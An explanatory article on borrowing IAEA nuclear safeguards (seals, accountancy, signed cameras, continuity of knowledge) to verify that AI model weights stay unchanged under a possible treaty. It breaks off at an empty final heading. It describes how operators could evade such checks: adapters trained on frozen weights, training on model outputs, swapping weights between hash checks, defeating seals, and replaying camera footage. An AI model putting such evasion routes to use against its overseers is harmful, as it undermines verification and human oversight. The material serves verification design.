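# IAEA Seals and Continuity of Knowledge as a Model for Verifying Unchanged AI Model Weights

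## The verification problem and how nuclear safeguards work

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Verifying that weights are unchanged means giving one party good evidence that another party's computers still hold the same list as before. No treaty requires this yet, but states would need it if they agreed to restrict the training of frontier models, the most capable of their day, while leaving everyone free to run approved existing models. Each state would declare that certain machines are for running those models, and its rivals would want to check. The nearest working precedent is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, measures a stock of uranium or plutonium, leaves it under seals and cameras, and returns months later with good grounds for thinking that nobody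 has touched it.

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to a *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for an international agreement to halt or limit AI development. The *Summary* covers a longer study that MIRI researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart published in November 2024. Because the same chips can do both, an inspector who finds a hall full of them learns little about what the owner does with them. Some companies, such as Groq, sell chips specialised for running models. MIRI expects these to be inefficient at large-scale training, if they work for it at all, but thinks a determined state might use them anyway. Inspectors could also watch power draw and network traffic from outside, though MIRI considers such indirect methods hard to make robust against an operator who is trying to cheat. Examining the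 weights is more direct, because training changes them and running a model does not.

### Weights, training and inference

These chips are accelerators, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Each has its own fast memory, where the weights have to be stored because the chip reads them repeatedly as it works.

Training starts from weights that are close to random. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the output was, and works out for every weight whether raising it a little would make the error larger or smaller. Then it nudges all of them in the helpful direction. One such step, a gradient update, looks like this in its simplest form:

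new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient lists how fast the error grows as each weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, described large runs as thousands or millions of these updates, performed on hundreds or thousands of linked accelerators over weeks or months. The largest runs have become much larger since. Frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists.

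During inference, the running of a finished model, the chip computes an answer from a question and the weights. It writes nothing back to the weights, so they remain bit-for-bit identical however many questions the model answers.

Changed weights on an inference machine are a strong sign that something other than inference happened there. Unchanged weights are weaker evidence that only inference happened. A developer can freeze the original weights, which would still match the approved list, and train an adapter, a small extra set of numbers used alongside them that alters the model's behaviour. The model's answers during what looks like honest inference can also serve as training data for a different model on another machine, which no check of the first machine's weights would reveal.

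### An example server, and how a hash works

A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has 1,128 GB of fast memory, or 141 GB per accelerator. If it runs a model with 400 billion weights, or parameters, at one byte each, the model takes up 400 GB. Split evenly, that puts 50 GB of weights on each accelerator and leaves 91 GB spare. During inference, the spare memory holds temporary data, mainly intermediate results for the conversations in progress. The spare memory across the server totals 728 GB, enough for a second model of the same size.

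This server has too little memory for ordinary training of the model it runs. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, because it stores the gradient and some running averages along with the weight itself. For 400 billion weights that makes 6,400 GB, so the operator would need at least six such servers working together, and in practice far more to finish in reasonable time. The server could train an adapter, however. An adapter with 4 billion numbers, a hundredth of the model's size, needs about 64 GB by the same rule, which fits in the spare memory with plenty of room for intermediate results.

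A hash function makes it possible to check 400 GB of weights without comparing them number by number. It turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single letter or the whole example model. The same input always gives the same hash, but flipping one of the model's 3.2 trillion bits changes about half of the hash's 256 bits. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that building a second file to match a given hash should take on the order of 2^256 attempts, which is out of reach for any computer. They also designed it so that nobody should be able to recover the weights from the hash, which lets an operator give the hash to a rival without revealing the model.

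Before monitoring begins, the verifier records a hash of the approved weights, called the reference hash. Later, the verifier asks for a new hash of what is in the server's memory and compares the two. Both sides must agree beforehand which bytes to hash and in what order. If the operator moves the model from eight accelerators to four, or stores the weights in a different number format, the hashes of the pieces change even though the model behaves the same or nearly so. For the example server, the simplest arrangement is eight reference hashes, one for each 50 GB share.

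Comparing hashes involves no measurement error, unlike measuring nuclear material. But a hash verifies the weights only at the moment the machine computes it. If the hashes match at noon on Monday and again at noon on Friday, the operator could still have loaded a different model, trained it, and restored the approved weights during the four days between. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because they see a facility only occasionally.

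### The idea of borrowing from nuclear verification

Several people have compared AI verification with nuclear verification. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that the same type of centrifuge can make uranium for reactors or for bombs, depending on how long it runs and how it is configured, and that states had nevertheless built an inspection system. He proposed that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, so that inspectors could later establish which training run had produced them. He cited closely related work by Mauricio Baker on the lessons of nuclear arms control. Akash Wasil and colleagues wrote about verifying AI agreements in 2024. Scher and Thiergart's study for MIRI, published the same year, includes the option of sending inspectors to data centres to count chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like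 START, the treaties under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board has since listed the division of computing power between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. It found no consensus on verification through the chips themselves between states that do not trust each other. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

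### Declarations

Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, defines them in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons. Safeguards rest on an agreement between the agency and each state, and these agreements differ in scope. The IAEA reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements in 2024, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires of every member without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan had agreements for specific items only. The five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty had voluntary agreements, under which the agency checks selected facilities. These five include the United States and China, home to the leading developers of frontier AI. A strict AI treaty might require full inspection of their data centres, which neither country has ever accepted for its nuclear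 industry.

Safeguards start with what the state declares. Under a comprehensive agreement, the government gives the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and keeps it up to date. It also submits design information for each facility, which inspectors compare with what they find on site. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) tutorial on safeguards, inspectors want to confirm that the information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility. The rest of the process depends on the initial report. In 2024 the agency drew no conclusion for 15 states, because an outdated protocol excused them from submitting the report and suspended the agency's right to inspect.

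Because a state can also leave things out of its declaration, many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA considers whether it can conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any the state might have hidden, only when that protocol is in force. It had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published in June 2026. The same gap would exist for AI. Even a perfect check of the declared servers cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, which is why Shavit's plan also includes tracking chips from the factory onwards.

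### Material accountancy

The states that negotiated the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971 made material accountancy the measure of fundamental importance, with containment and surveillance as important complements. Accountancy comes first because it yields a quantity in kilograms that inspectors can compare with the declared amount.

It works much like a stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator keeps books for each area of the plant and at intervals measures everything in it. The test is a subtraction:

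material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be exactly zero for material that comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas never get exactly zero because every measurement carries some error, so the question is whether the remainder is small enough for error to explain. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency routinely prepares a statistical evaluation for each such plant that holds or processes more than one "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kg.

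At a very large plant, measurement errors alone can exceed one significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurements were off by one per cent, an illustrative figure, the uncertainty over a year would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Engineers designed more than 20 monitoring systems for Rokkasho, with hundreds of radiation detectors, according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*.

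Safeguards inspections are slow, physical work. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes a day's work by a team of inspectors, usually two to ten people. After clearing security, they spend the rest of the morning on the facility's accounting records. In the afternoon they compare the records with the material, carrying up to 15 kg of equipment for four to six hours. At a spent fuel pond, they stand on a bridge over the water. One inspector identifies the fuel assemblies through a special camera while a colleague checks them against the declared list. They may ask the operator to move an assembly for a closer look, or wipe surfaces with cotton to pick up traces of undeclared material. Samples of the nuclear material, about a gram of uranium or some milligrams of plutonium at most, go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria.

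### Containment and surveillance

Inspectors are absent from most sites for most of the year. In 2023, by the IAEA's count, they spent 14,302 days in the field, and the agency was responsible for 1,367 facilities and other locations. That is an average of about ten inspector-days per location, and because several inspectors often visit together, ten inspector-days can mean only a few days on site. The agency concentrates its effort on the most sensitive material, so many locations receive far less.

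Containment and surveillance cover the time between inspections. Containment means walls, casks and other structures that nobody can get through unnoticed. Inspectors close the openings with seals that show whether someone has opened them, and install cameras and radiation detectors to record what happens while they are away. These measures are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, so that inspectors can still rely on last year's measurement of what is in a cask. Inspectors can check a seal on a cask of spent fuel in minutes, whereas measuring the fuel again could mean opening the cask. A camera can record the whole refuelling of a reactor, which can take weeks. In its 2025 report, the IAEA still counted containment and sealing among the most important elements of its verification work.

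Analysts at headquarters compare each state's declarations with results from the field, satellite images and trade data. The agency uses this comparison to draw its yearly conclusion about that state.

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals. These are the newest figures, and they come from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The latest count of facilities is from 2024, when the IAEA worked at more than 1,380 facilities and locations. The number of seals has gradually fallen from about 27,900 in 2021, while the number of sites has risen slowly.

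These numbers are small by the standards of the AI industry. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, a size that companies have already built, contains 12,500 servers like the one in the example. With one seal on each server, two such data centres would need more seals than the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Inspectors could use fewer seals by sealing racks or whole rooms, but the seal would then have to be broken each time a technician needed to replace a failed part.

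## Seals: what an intact seal proves

If an inspector seals a cask in March and finds the seal intact in November, she has evidence about the whole period in between, even though she wasn't watching the cask. A matching hash, by contrast, shows only what a server's memory held at the moment of the check.

A seal gives way easily but leaves evidence of the opening for an inspector to find later. A lock, by contrast, resists entry, and an alarm reports an entry as it happens, which helps only if somebody is close enough to respond. Tearing off a seal gains a cheat very little, because the inspector will see that it is missing or damaged. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a 2006 paper by Johnston, Warner and colleagues from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, reserves the word "defeat" for removing a seal and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without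 anyone noticing.

### The seal, the wire and the container

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) treats the seal as one part of a sealing system. The other parts are the container and whatever attaches the seal to it, usually a wire or optical fibre threaded through the lid. Inspectors must examine all three before they can conclude that the contents have not changed.

Suppose an inspector measures the plutonium in a steel drum, closes the lid and fastens it with a sealed wire. While she is away, the operator cuts a hole in the bottom, swaps the plutonium for something of the same weight and welds the hole shut. When she returns, the seal is genuine and intact, but this doesn't show that the plutonium is still inside, because the operator never opened the lid. The operator could also open the lid without damaging the seal or the wire if the wire runs through a metal strap that unscrews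 from the outside.

So inspectors also have to examine the container, which is difficult when it is a loaded spent fuel cask that can weigh more than 100 tonnes. They can put a seal between the cask and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, the cask has not moved, and inspectors do not need to lift it to check its underside. When a cask goes into service, a laser scanner can map the weld that closes it, and a later scan shows whether anyone has cut and remade the weld. The IAEA reports that inspectors used this scanner on dry storage casks in Canada in 2024. By the end of that year, five facilities in four states also had a "laser curtain", which detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask in it.

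Intact seals on a server's case can show at most that nobody opened the case. Unlike plutonium in a sealed drum, data can move in and out of a server through its network cable without breaking a seal.

What an intact seal proves also depends on what inspectors knew about the contents when they closed the container. They sometimes seal material before measuring it, to keep it unchanged until they can. An intact seal then shows that the original contents are still there, but only the later measurement can establish what they are. If inspectors measured the material before sealing it and got it wrong, their record is still wrong even if the seal is intact.

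### From attachment to verdict

The IAEA's traditional seal dates from the 1960s. It has a metal base and a copper cap, together no larger than a coin. The seal is passive, meaning it has no electronics to monitor whether it is still closed, and inspectors use each one only once.

IAEA staff prepare each seal at headquarters in Vienna. Every seal has a number, but numbers are easy to copy, so staff also scratch a random pattern by hand into the inside of the seal and record it before issuing the seal to an inspector. At the facility, the inspector runs a multi-strand wire around the item, threads it between the seal's base and cap, and snaps the two together. The closed seal hides the scratches, so a forger would have to get inside it to copy them.

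On the next visit, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, the inspector confirms that nobody has tampered with the wire or the enclosure. She then cuts the wire, attaches a new seal, and takes the old seal, its base and the wire back to Vienna. Staff at headquarters compare the scratches with the record and look for signs of tampering, so the verdict comes only after the inspector has left the site. If the seal is a fake, somebody has to go back and find out what happened to the material. The checks also take considerable time and money, according to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a rival design from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

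The IAEA designed the replacement, the field-verifiable passive seal, to give inspectors a result sooner. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and inspectors can attach it without tools. Structures and patterns etched into the surfaces of its parts make each seal unique. When an inspector attaches one, she takes three reference photographs with a special reader and enters the seal's location, and the reader sends this information to headquarters. On a later visit she photographs the seal again, and the comparison shows on the spot whether it is the same seal and whether anyone has tampered with it. According to the IAEA, the reader also records who attached and checked the seal and when, which inspectors used to write down by hand. The agency made a pilot batch in 2022 and planned to expand the seal's use from 2023. In mid-2025 the new seal was still gradually replacing the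 old one.

This design relies less on a laboratory in Vienna and more on a handheld device and stored reference photographs. A cheat who could alter the photographs would not need to copy the etched pattern.

Another passive seal, COBRA, becomes unique when it is closed. The seal joins the two ends of a cable that contains many fine optical fibres, and closing the seal body cuts some of them at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, the uncut fibres form a pattern of bright dots. She photographs the pattern and compares it with a second photograph at the next visit. Because the pattern is random, nobody can prepare a matching seal in advance. In 2016, the IAEA was using about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically together with metal ones.

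### Active seals

All these passive seals can reveal that somebody opened a container since the last visit, but not when. Legitimate openings also break them, so an inspector has to be there with a new seal whenever the operator needs to get in.

An active seal contains a battery and electronics, and inspectors can reuse it. The Electronic Optical Sealing System, which the IAEA has used for many years, sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre at short intervals. While the pulses return, the loop is closed. When someone opens the loop, the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening in encrypted memory. Inspectors can therefore let the operator or the national authorities open and close the seal, then compare the log with the operator's declarations. If the operator declared maintenance from 09:00 to 11:30 on 3 March, the log should show one opening at that time. The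 operator would need to explain a second opening at 02:10 on 9 March.

The log is useful only if the operator cannot rewrite it. Active seals protect it with cryptography, for example with digital signatures. The seal holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each log entry. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. If the operator changes "02:10" to "09:10", the signature no longer matches the entry. The private key also makes the seal unique because no other device holds it, just as a passive seal is unique because of a pattern that is hard to reproduce.

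The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal has begun to replace the older electronic seal. By mid-2025, the IAEA had deployed it at eight facilities in four states and had finished designing a wireless version. "Asymmetric" refers to its use of two different keys, which allow a national or regional inspectorate that shares a seal with the IAEA to check the seal's data without being able to forge them.

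An active seal would suit a data centre better than a metal one, since technicians could replace a failed part without waiting for an inspector. But the seal's log records only when the case was open, not what happened inside. A technician carrying out a declared two-hour repair might also do something undeclared. Inspectors would need other evidence for that time, such as camera footage.

### A yes-or-no test

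A seal check either finds evidence of tampering or does not, unlike a plutonium measurement, which gives a number with some error. The IAEA calls a seal check an attributes test. Its planners often simplify their calculations by assuming that such tests are never wrong, though some calculations allow for mistakes.

An inspector can report tampering that never happened or accept a seal that someone has defeated. A false alarm wastes time and damages goodwill, but the error is usually discovered. Seals can break by accident or because someone had to open a container in an emergency, so the IAEA does not treat a broken seal as proof that material is missing. It measures the material to find out. Accepting a defeated seal is worse because nothing prompts a second check.

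Designers have trouble reducing either missed tampering or false alarms without increasing the other. The seal that White and colleagues are developing at Sandia is a transparent puck full of multicoloured beads, which turn black when air gets in, making tampering hard to miss. Of 83 pucks they assembled for testing, one turned black when it left the air-free chamber and four more when someone inserted the wire. The rest worked at first, but those with openings for a wire darkened over three to four months, enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. The IAEA had asked for a seal that would last up to three years.

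Missed tampering also upsets the arithmetic of sampling. When there are too many items to check them all, the IAEA uses this formula to decide how many to examine:

number to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, and β is the chance of failure that the agency will accept. D is the number of items the operator would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of material that matters. If a store holds 100 sealed casks and the operator would need to open four, inspectors must check 44 seals to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four.

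The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a defeated seal will recognise it. If she recognises only half of them, checking 44 seals gives about a 63 per cent chance of catching the operator, and she would have to check nearly 90 to get back to 90 per cent. If the operator can defeat a seal without leaving a trace, the inspector could check all 100 and find nothing. The value of a seal programme therefore depends heavily on how hard the seals are to defeat.

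### The Los Alamos tests

The best-known evidence on what an intact seal proves comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, where Roger Johnston and his colleagues collected seals and tried to defeat them in the early 2000s. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) described 289 attacks, with at least one for every seal the team had tested. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs closely and demonstrated 393 attacks. The collection ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest.

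For each design, the team timed one person who had practised the attack and worked alone with low-tech tools. All 244 seals failed. The fastest attack on each seal took a median of 43 seconds and a mean of 1.4 minutes. Tools and supplies for an attack cost a median of 5 dollars. The team needed a median of 12 minutes to think of the attack that eventually worked, but learning to carry it out well often took much longer.

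More expensive seals were barely more secure. Price correlated only weakly with defeat time (r = 0.10), accounting for about one per cent of the variation. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. Electronic seals, at least as designed and used at the time, did no better than many cheap mechanical ones.

Johnston and colleagues found a simple and inexpensive countermeasure for 60 per cent of the attacks, and a feasible but more difficult or expensive one for another 27 per cent. Some countermeasures were small changes to the seal, but more were changes to how people install and inspect it. Inspectors can look for the right signs if they know how a particular seal fails and have handled many tampered examples. The team found that many users of seals were unwilling or unable to pay for the training and practice this takes. In their 2002 report they wrote that users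 almost never adopted even the simple changes.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, reported that their tests included at least 20 seals then in use for nuclear purposes somewhere in the world, and that they defeated all of them quickly with low-tech methods. They also pointed out that international inspection is an unusual security problem. The owner of a building normally guards it against a few thieves with limited means, but under a treaty the suspected cheat is a state that owns the building and can draw on national laboratories, and the inspectors are absent most of the time.

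For such an adversary, the difference between 43 seconds and 43 minutes hardly matters. An operator who has months between inspections could use an attack that takes a week, unless a camera records the seal. The need for practice would not deter a state, though it might deter a thief. The short times still suggest that the designers included few real obstacles to attack.

### What the tests leave open about today's seals

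The team published pooled results, without defeat times for named products, so the 43-second median is not a figure for any particular IAEA seal. Most of the seals that inspectors now use or are adopting may not have been in the sample. The field-verifiable seal and the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal are newer than the study. White and colleagues say the IAEA's requirements for passive loop seals are so strict that commercial products do not meet them. The requirements include an identity for each seal that a verifier can measure but nobody can reproduce, and a wire that nobody can remove and replace undetected.

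The IAEA also tests equipment itself before inspectors may use it. It checks that the equipment works safely and securely as designed, and has its own staff, outside experts, or both look for weaknesses. No comparable set of defeat times for the newer seals appears to be public, so outsiders have to take much of the seals' security on trust. The agency also had to balance security against cost and ease of use, according to the 2021 paper *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*.

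The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025. It calculates this figure from the number of system failures, so the figure measures how reliably the equipment ran, and a seal that someone had defeated without detection would count as working normally.

Inspectors can make cheating harder by using two different seals on one container, as they did with COBRA and metal seals. If an inspector had an independent 50% chance of recognising tampering with each seal, she would catch the cheat 75% of the time. But two seals on a drum's lid would not reveal a hole in its bottom, so a second measure helps most when it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Replacing seals regularly also helps. White and colleagues note that a seal left in place for years gives an adversary years to plan an attack on it,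 and that a design in long service gives him time to exploit any weakness he finds. The traditional metal seal has been in service for about sixty years.

### Seals that start with a secret

Johnston's team thought that conventional seals had a basic flaw that better materials would not fix. Once opened, such a seal has to preserve the evidence of the opening until an inspector comes. Until then, the person who opened it has the seal and can try to hide or erase the evidence, or replace the seal with a fresh counterfeit.

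They proposed the reverse, a seal that stores a secret from the moment it is installed and erases it as soon as it detects an opening. The inspector later checks for the secret, and if it is missing or wrong, somebody has opened the container. The team called the secret "anti-evidence" because finding it intact is evidence that tampering has *not* happened.

The Time Trap, one of their prototypes, is a small battery-powered device with about $8 worth of parts that sits inside the container. When the user presses the start button, the device generates a new secret key from the exact microsecond of the press, and the verifier keeps a copy. Every minute, the device computes a new two-letter code from the key and the time, but displays nothing. When its light sensor detects that the container is open, the device erases the key within microseconds. It then displays the time of opening and the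 code for that minute, and the display no longer changes.

The inspector also triggers the seal when she opens the container. If she opens it at 2:05 p.m., the display should show that time and the code that headquarters can compute for that time from its own copy of the key.

If an intruder opened the container at 02:10 that morning, the display would be stuck at that time. The missing key would reveal the intrusion, and he cannot restore a key he does not know. He could build a perfect copy of the device and make it display any time he likes, but when the inspector visits, it would have to show the right code for 14:05, which the code for 02:10 does not reveal. He could guess, but each of the two letters comes from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and his single try has a 0.59 per cent chance of success. He could also try to work back from the displayed code to the key, but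 about 400 of the 65,535 possible keys would have produced the same code, so he would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of picking the right one.

These odds suit a cheap device that a person reads by eye. A seal with an electronic reader could use a 256-bit secret, which nobody could guess.

If headquarters does not tell the inspector the correct code in advance, she can report it only by opening the container and looking. A correct report therefore proves that she did the check. She can send it over an ordinary telephone line, because anyone who altered the message could not turn a wrong code into the right one. Johnston and colleagues thought the method would also help where inspectors may only watch the operator's staff attach the seals, since the staff could secretly fail to close a conventional seal properly or swap it for another.

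The principle can extend to the active seals that inspectors already use. If a seal erases its private key when someone breaks into the housing, the key can serve as anti-evidence, because the seal can no longer sign its log. Sandia's coloured pucks work in a related way, with a pattern of beads that disappears when air gets in. Anyone can see the pattern, so the pucks rely on it being hard to reproduce.

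This depends on the intruder having no copy of what the seal erases. An operator can keep copies of the approved model weights, so finding the right weights in a server's memory is not anti-evidence, even though the check looks similar.

An anti-evidence seal can still fail if its sensors miss the entry or if an intruder reads the secret before the seal finishes erasing it. The verifier must also keep its own copy of the secret safe, because an intruder who obtains it can program it into a counterfeit. A dead battery looks the same as tampering, so every battery failure causes a false alarm. Johnston and colleagues rated the Time Trap's security as high, but called all such ratings speculation because none of their five prototypes was a finished product and a seal's weaknesses depend on the exact details of its design and use.

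## Cameras and continuity of knowledge

Inspectors often have to account for all the nuclear fuel in a hall that has doors, a crane and people working in it. Seals alone cannot show who came and went, so inspectors combine them with cameras and radiation detectors. They try to keep a record complete enough that they can still rely on last year's measurement.

The task resembles an exercise in *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories. The class puts an object in a box, and the instructor takes the box away for the night. The students must think of ways to detect any attempt to remove, replace or alter the object.

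In *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, Bean, Blair and Pickett define continuity of knowledge as the outcome of a system of information about an item or activity. The information must be "uninterrupted and authentic" and enough for the IAEA to conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful use. Because continuity of knowledge is an outcome, inspectors can carry out every planned check and still not achieve it.

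### The argument and how it can fail

For a single item, the doctrine comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Inspectors measured the item correctly at the start.
2. Walls, seals or cameras covered every way of reaching it.
3. The seals and recordings are genuine.
4. The record runs from the measurement until now without a gap.

If all four are true, the item there now is the one the inspectors measured, but no three of them are enough to establish that.

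The initial measurement can be wrong. A spent fuel assembly is a bundle of long rods, or pins, that glows blue under water. An inspector above the pond can use a viewing device to tell an assembly from an object that isn't fuel. But if the operator replaced a few pins with steel ones before the inspector first looked, the assembly would still glow, and even flawless seals and images would preserve a wrong description for decades. The IAEA also has an instrument that maps an assembly's gamma rays and can detect a single missing pin, which is a good reason to use it before the record begins.

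Inspectors can also miss an opening. Suppose a vault has a camera on its door and a seal on its loading hatch, but its back wall has a pipe duct just wide enough for a can of plutonium. The operator left the duct off the drawings. Someone could move a can through the duct, and the camera's recording would still be genuine and complete, showing a closed door. Inspectors compare a building with its declared design partly to find such openings.

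An operator can defeat a camera that runs continuously and covers a vault's only entrance by cutting into its cable and sending old footage to the recorder. Sandia warns of this trick in its slides and refers students to the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which thieves show a casino's guards false footage of its vault.

Finally, the lights might go out for forty minutes. Somebody could swap the item in the dark, and genuine images from the rest of the year would not rule that out.

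The argument also assumes that the item does not change by itself. This is true of stored fuel, apart from predictable radioactive decay, but not of material in a processing plant. Bean and colleagues give the example of an operator who divides the contents of one container among three others. Some material stays behind in the first container, the pipes or the filters, so the total becomes less certain even if inspectors measure every part. Inspectors at such plants also have to monitor the process, using instruments that measure tank levels and flow rates. Model weights on an inference server are more like stored fuel in this respect.

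### How confidence declines between checks

Confidence in the record is highest just after a measurement and falls as time passes, because more could have happened. A new check raises it again, and a broken camera makes it drop suddenly. Below some level, the inspectors can no longer rely on the record and have to measure the item again. Bean and colleagues express the confidence that one method provides as a product:

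confidence in a method = c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × …

Each factor is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of one thing the method depends on, such as the first measurement, the surveillance or the authentication of the data. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, their product is about 0.81. If the authentication is worthless, its factor is zero, which makes the product zero however good the pictures are.

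They propose a weighted average for combining several methods, and call this a significant simplification. The average can understate the chance of detecting tampering. If two independent methods would each detect it 80 per cent of the time, at least one would detect it 96 per cent of the time, but the average is still 80. Adding a third independent method that works half the time would lower an equally weighted average to 70 per cent, even though it would make cheating harder for the operator.

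There is also little data to put into such formulas. Richter points out in *Containment and Surveillance* that nobody can determine the probability of detecting diversion at facilities where inspectors make only qualitative measurements, or none. Bean and colleagues themselves call for a rigorous analysis of how much confidence each technology adds. The product is still a useful reminder that one failed component can make a method worthless.

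How often inspectors need to check depends on how fast someone could cheat. Bean and colleagues borrow a rule from digital sound recording, where engineers must sample a signal at a rate at least twice its highest frequency. They apply it to a store of fresh low-enriched uranium reactor fuel. To use the fuel in a weapon, the operator would have to take enough to contain 75 kg of uranium-235 and enrich it further at a secret plant. If that took twelve months, a check at least every six months would be enough, because the fuel would still be missing when the inspectors came.

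The equipment needs to be checked much more often than inspectors look at it. An inspector might look at an electronic seal once a month, but the seal tests itself for tampering every millisecond and its connection to the data recorder every few seconds.

### What the cameras record

IAEA cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to analyse. In 2016, IAEA staff explained that the interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. Cameras in enrichment plants take pictures more often than those in storage areas, where nobody can move the material without first bringing in a crane.

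According to Sandia's slides, the interval between pictures must be shorter than the shortest time in which an item could be removed. Inspectors also need two pictures of a moving item to tell which way it went. If removing a cask takes at least twenty minutes, a picture every ten minutes will always capture the removal at least twice. This produces about 13,000 pictures in ninety days, compared with nearly 7.8 million at one per second.

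Early inspectors had far fewer pictures to work with. By 1978 the IAEA's main surveillance system was a pair of Minolta film cameras. Later versions of the camera could take 7,200 frames, or one every eighteen minutes if inspectors were away for three months. According to Richter, some inspectors had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs.

To reduce the number of pictures, a camera can record only when something triggers it, such as a change in the scene, a radiation detector or an electronic seal. Richter reports that triggering can cut the number by a factor of up to 20, which would leave about 650 of the 13,000. But if the trigger misses a movement, there is no picture to review.

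Cameras cannot measure radiation, so inspectors often study the pictures together with data from radiation detectors. If the neutron count rises at 14:20, the picture from that minute may show a loaded cask passing the detector.

A faster camera can also cover a short, predictable absence of inspectors. Sandia and ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, built one for unannounced inspections, where up to two hours can pass between the announcement at the gate and the inspectors' arrival at the place they want to see. The camera takes pictures at short intervals during that time, so the operator cannot clear anything away unseen.

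### Why inspectors can trust the pictures

The camera digitally signs its images, much as an active seal signs its log, so inspectors can detect any alteration. Encryption keeps others from viewing images of a sensitive plant, but does not by itself show that the images are genuine.

Even if the camera signs every picture, an operator could replay old pictures or delete incriminating ones without invalidating any signature. The system therefore also has to protect the order and timing of the pictures, for instance by having the camera sign a time and serial number with each one. Inspectors can then notice if a number is missing or repeated.

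Cryptography also cannot reveal that someone has put a photograph of an undisturbed room in front of the lens, because the camera's signature on its image of the photograph would be valid. Inspectors have to guard against this by other means, such as a second camera with a view of the first.

An operator who got inside the camera could steal its signing key or feed false images to its electronics. The current model keeps the optical sensor, critical electronics and keys in a protected core that detects attempts to break in. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors can seal the housings used for such equipment, and tampering leaves marks on their surface coating, such as anodised aluminium. Nobody can reach the hinges while the housing is closed, and guards over the cable and ventilation openings keep out probes.

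Because the camera signs each picture at the source, the IAEA does not have to trust the cables and computers that handle it afterwards. Richter explains that this equipment can be ordinary commercial products and that outside contractors can repair it. It can also fail for a while without any pictures being lost, provided the camera has its own power supply and enough memory to store them until the connection returns. Only the camera and its memory must run without interruption, which makes a gap in the record much easier to avoid.

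Where the state agrees, the equipment sends its data to Vienna or a regional office. This saves trips to collect the data, and status reports let staff see that a battery is failing before the pictures stop. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine use of remote transmission at the power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It also said that its cameras, seals and unattended monitors played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors had trouble getting in, particularly in Ukraine. Operators worry that the connection could let outsiders into other systems at the plant, and some arrangements delay the transmission of pictures.

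The pictures are useful mainly when an inspector compares them with what the operator declared. If the operator reported moving two casks on 12 May, the pictures should show exactly two casks leaving that day. The inspector can mark the part of the view that matters, such as the surface of a pond, and software then selects the pictures in which something moved there. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reports that this analysis substantially reduces inspectors' review time.

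### Dual containment and surveillance

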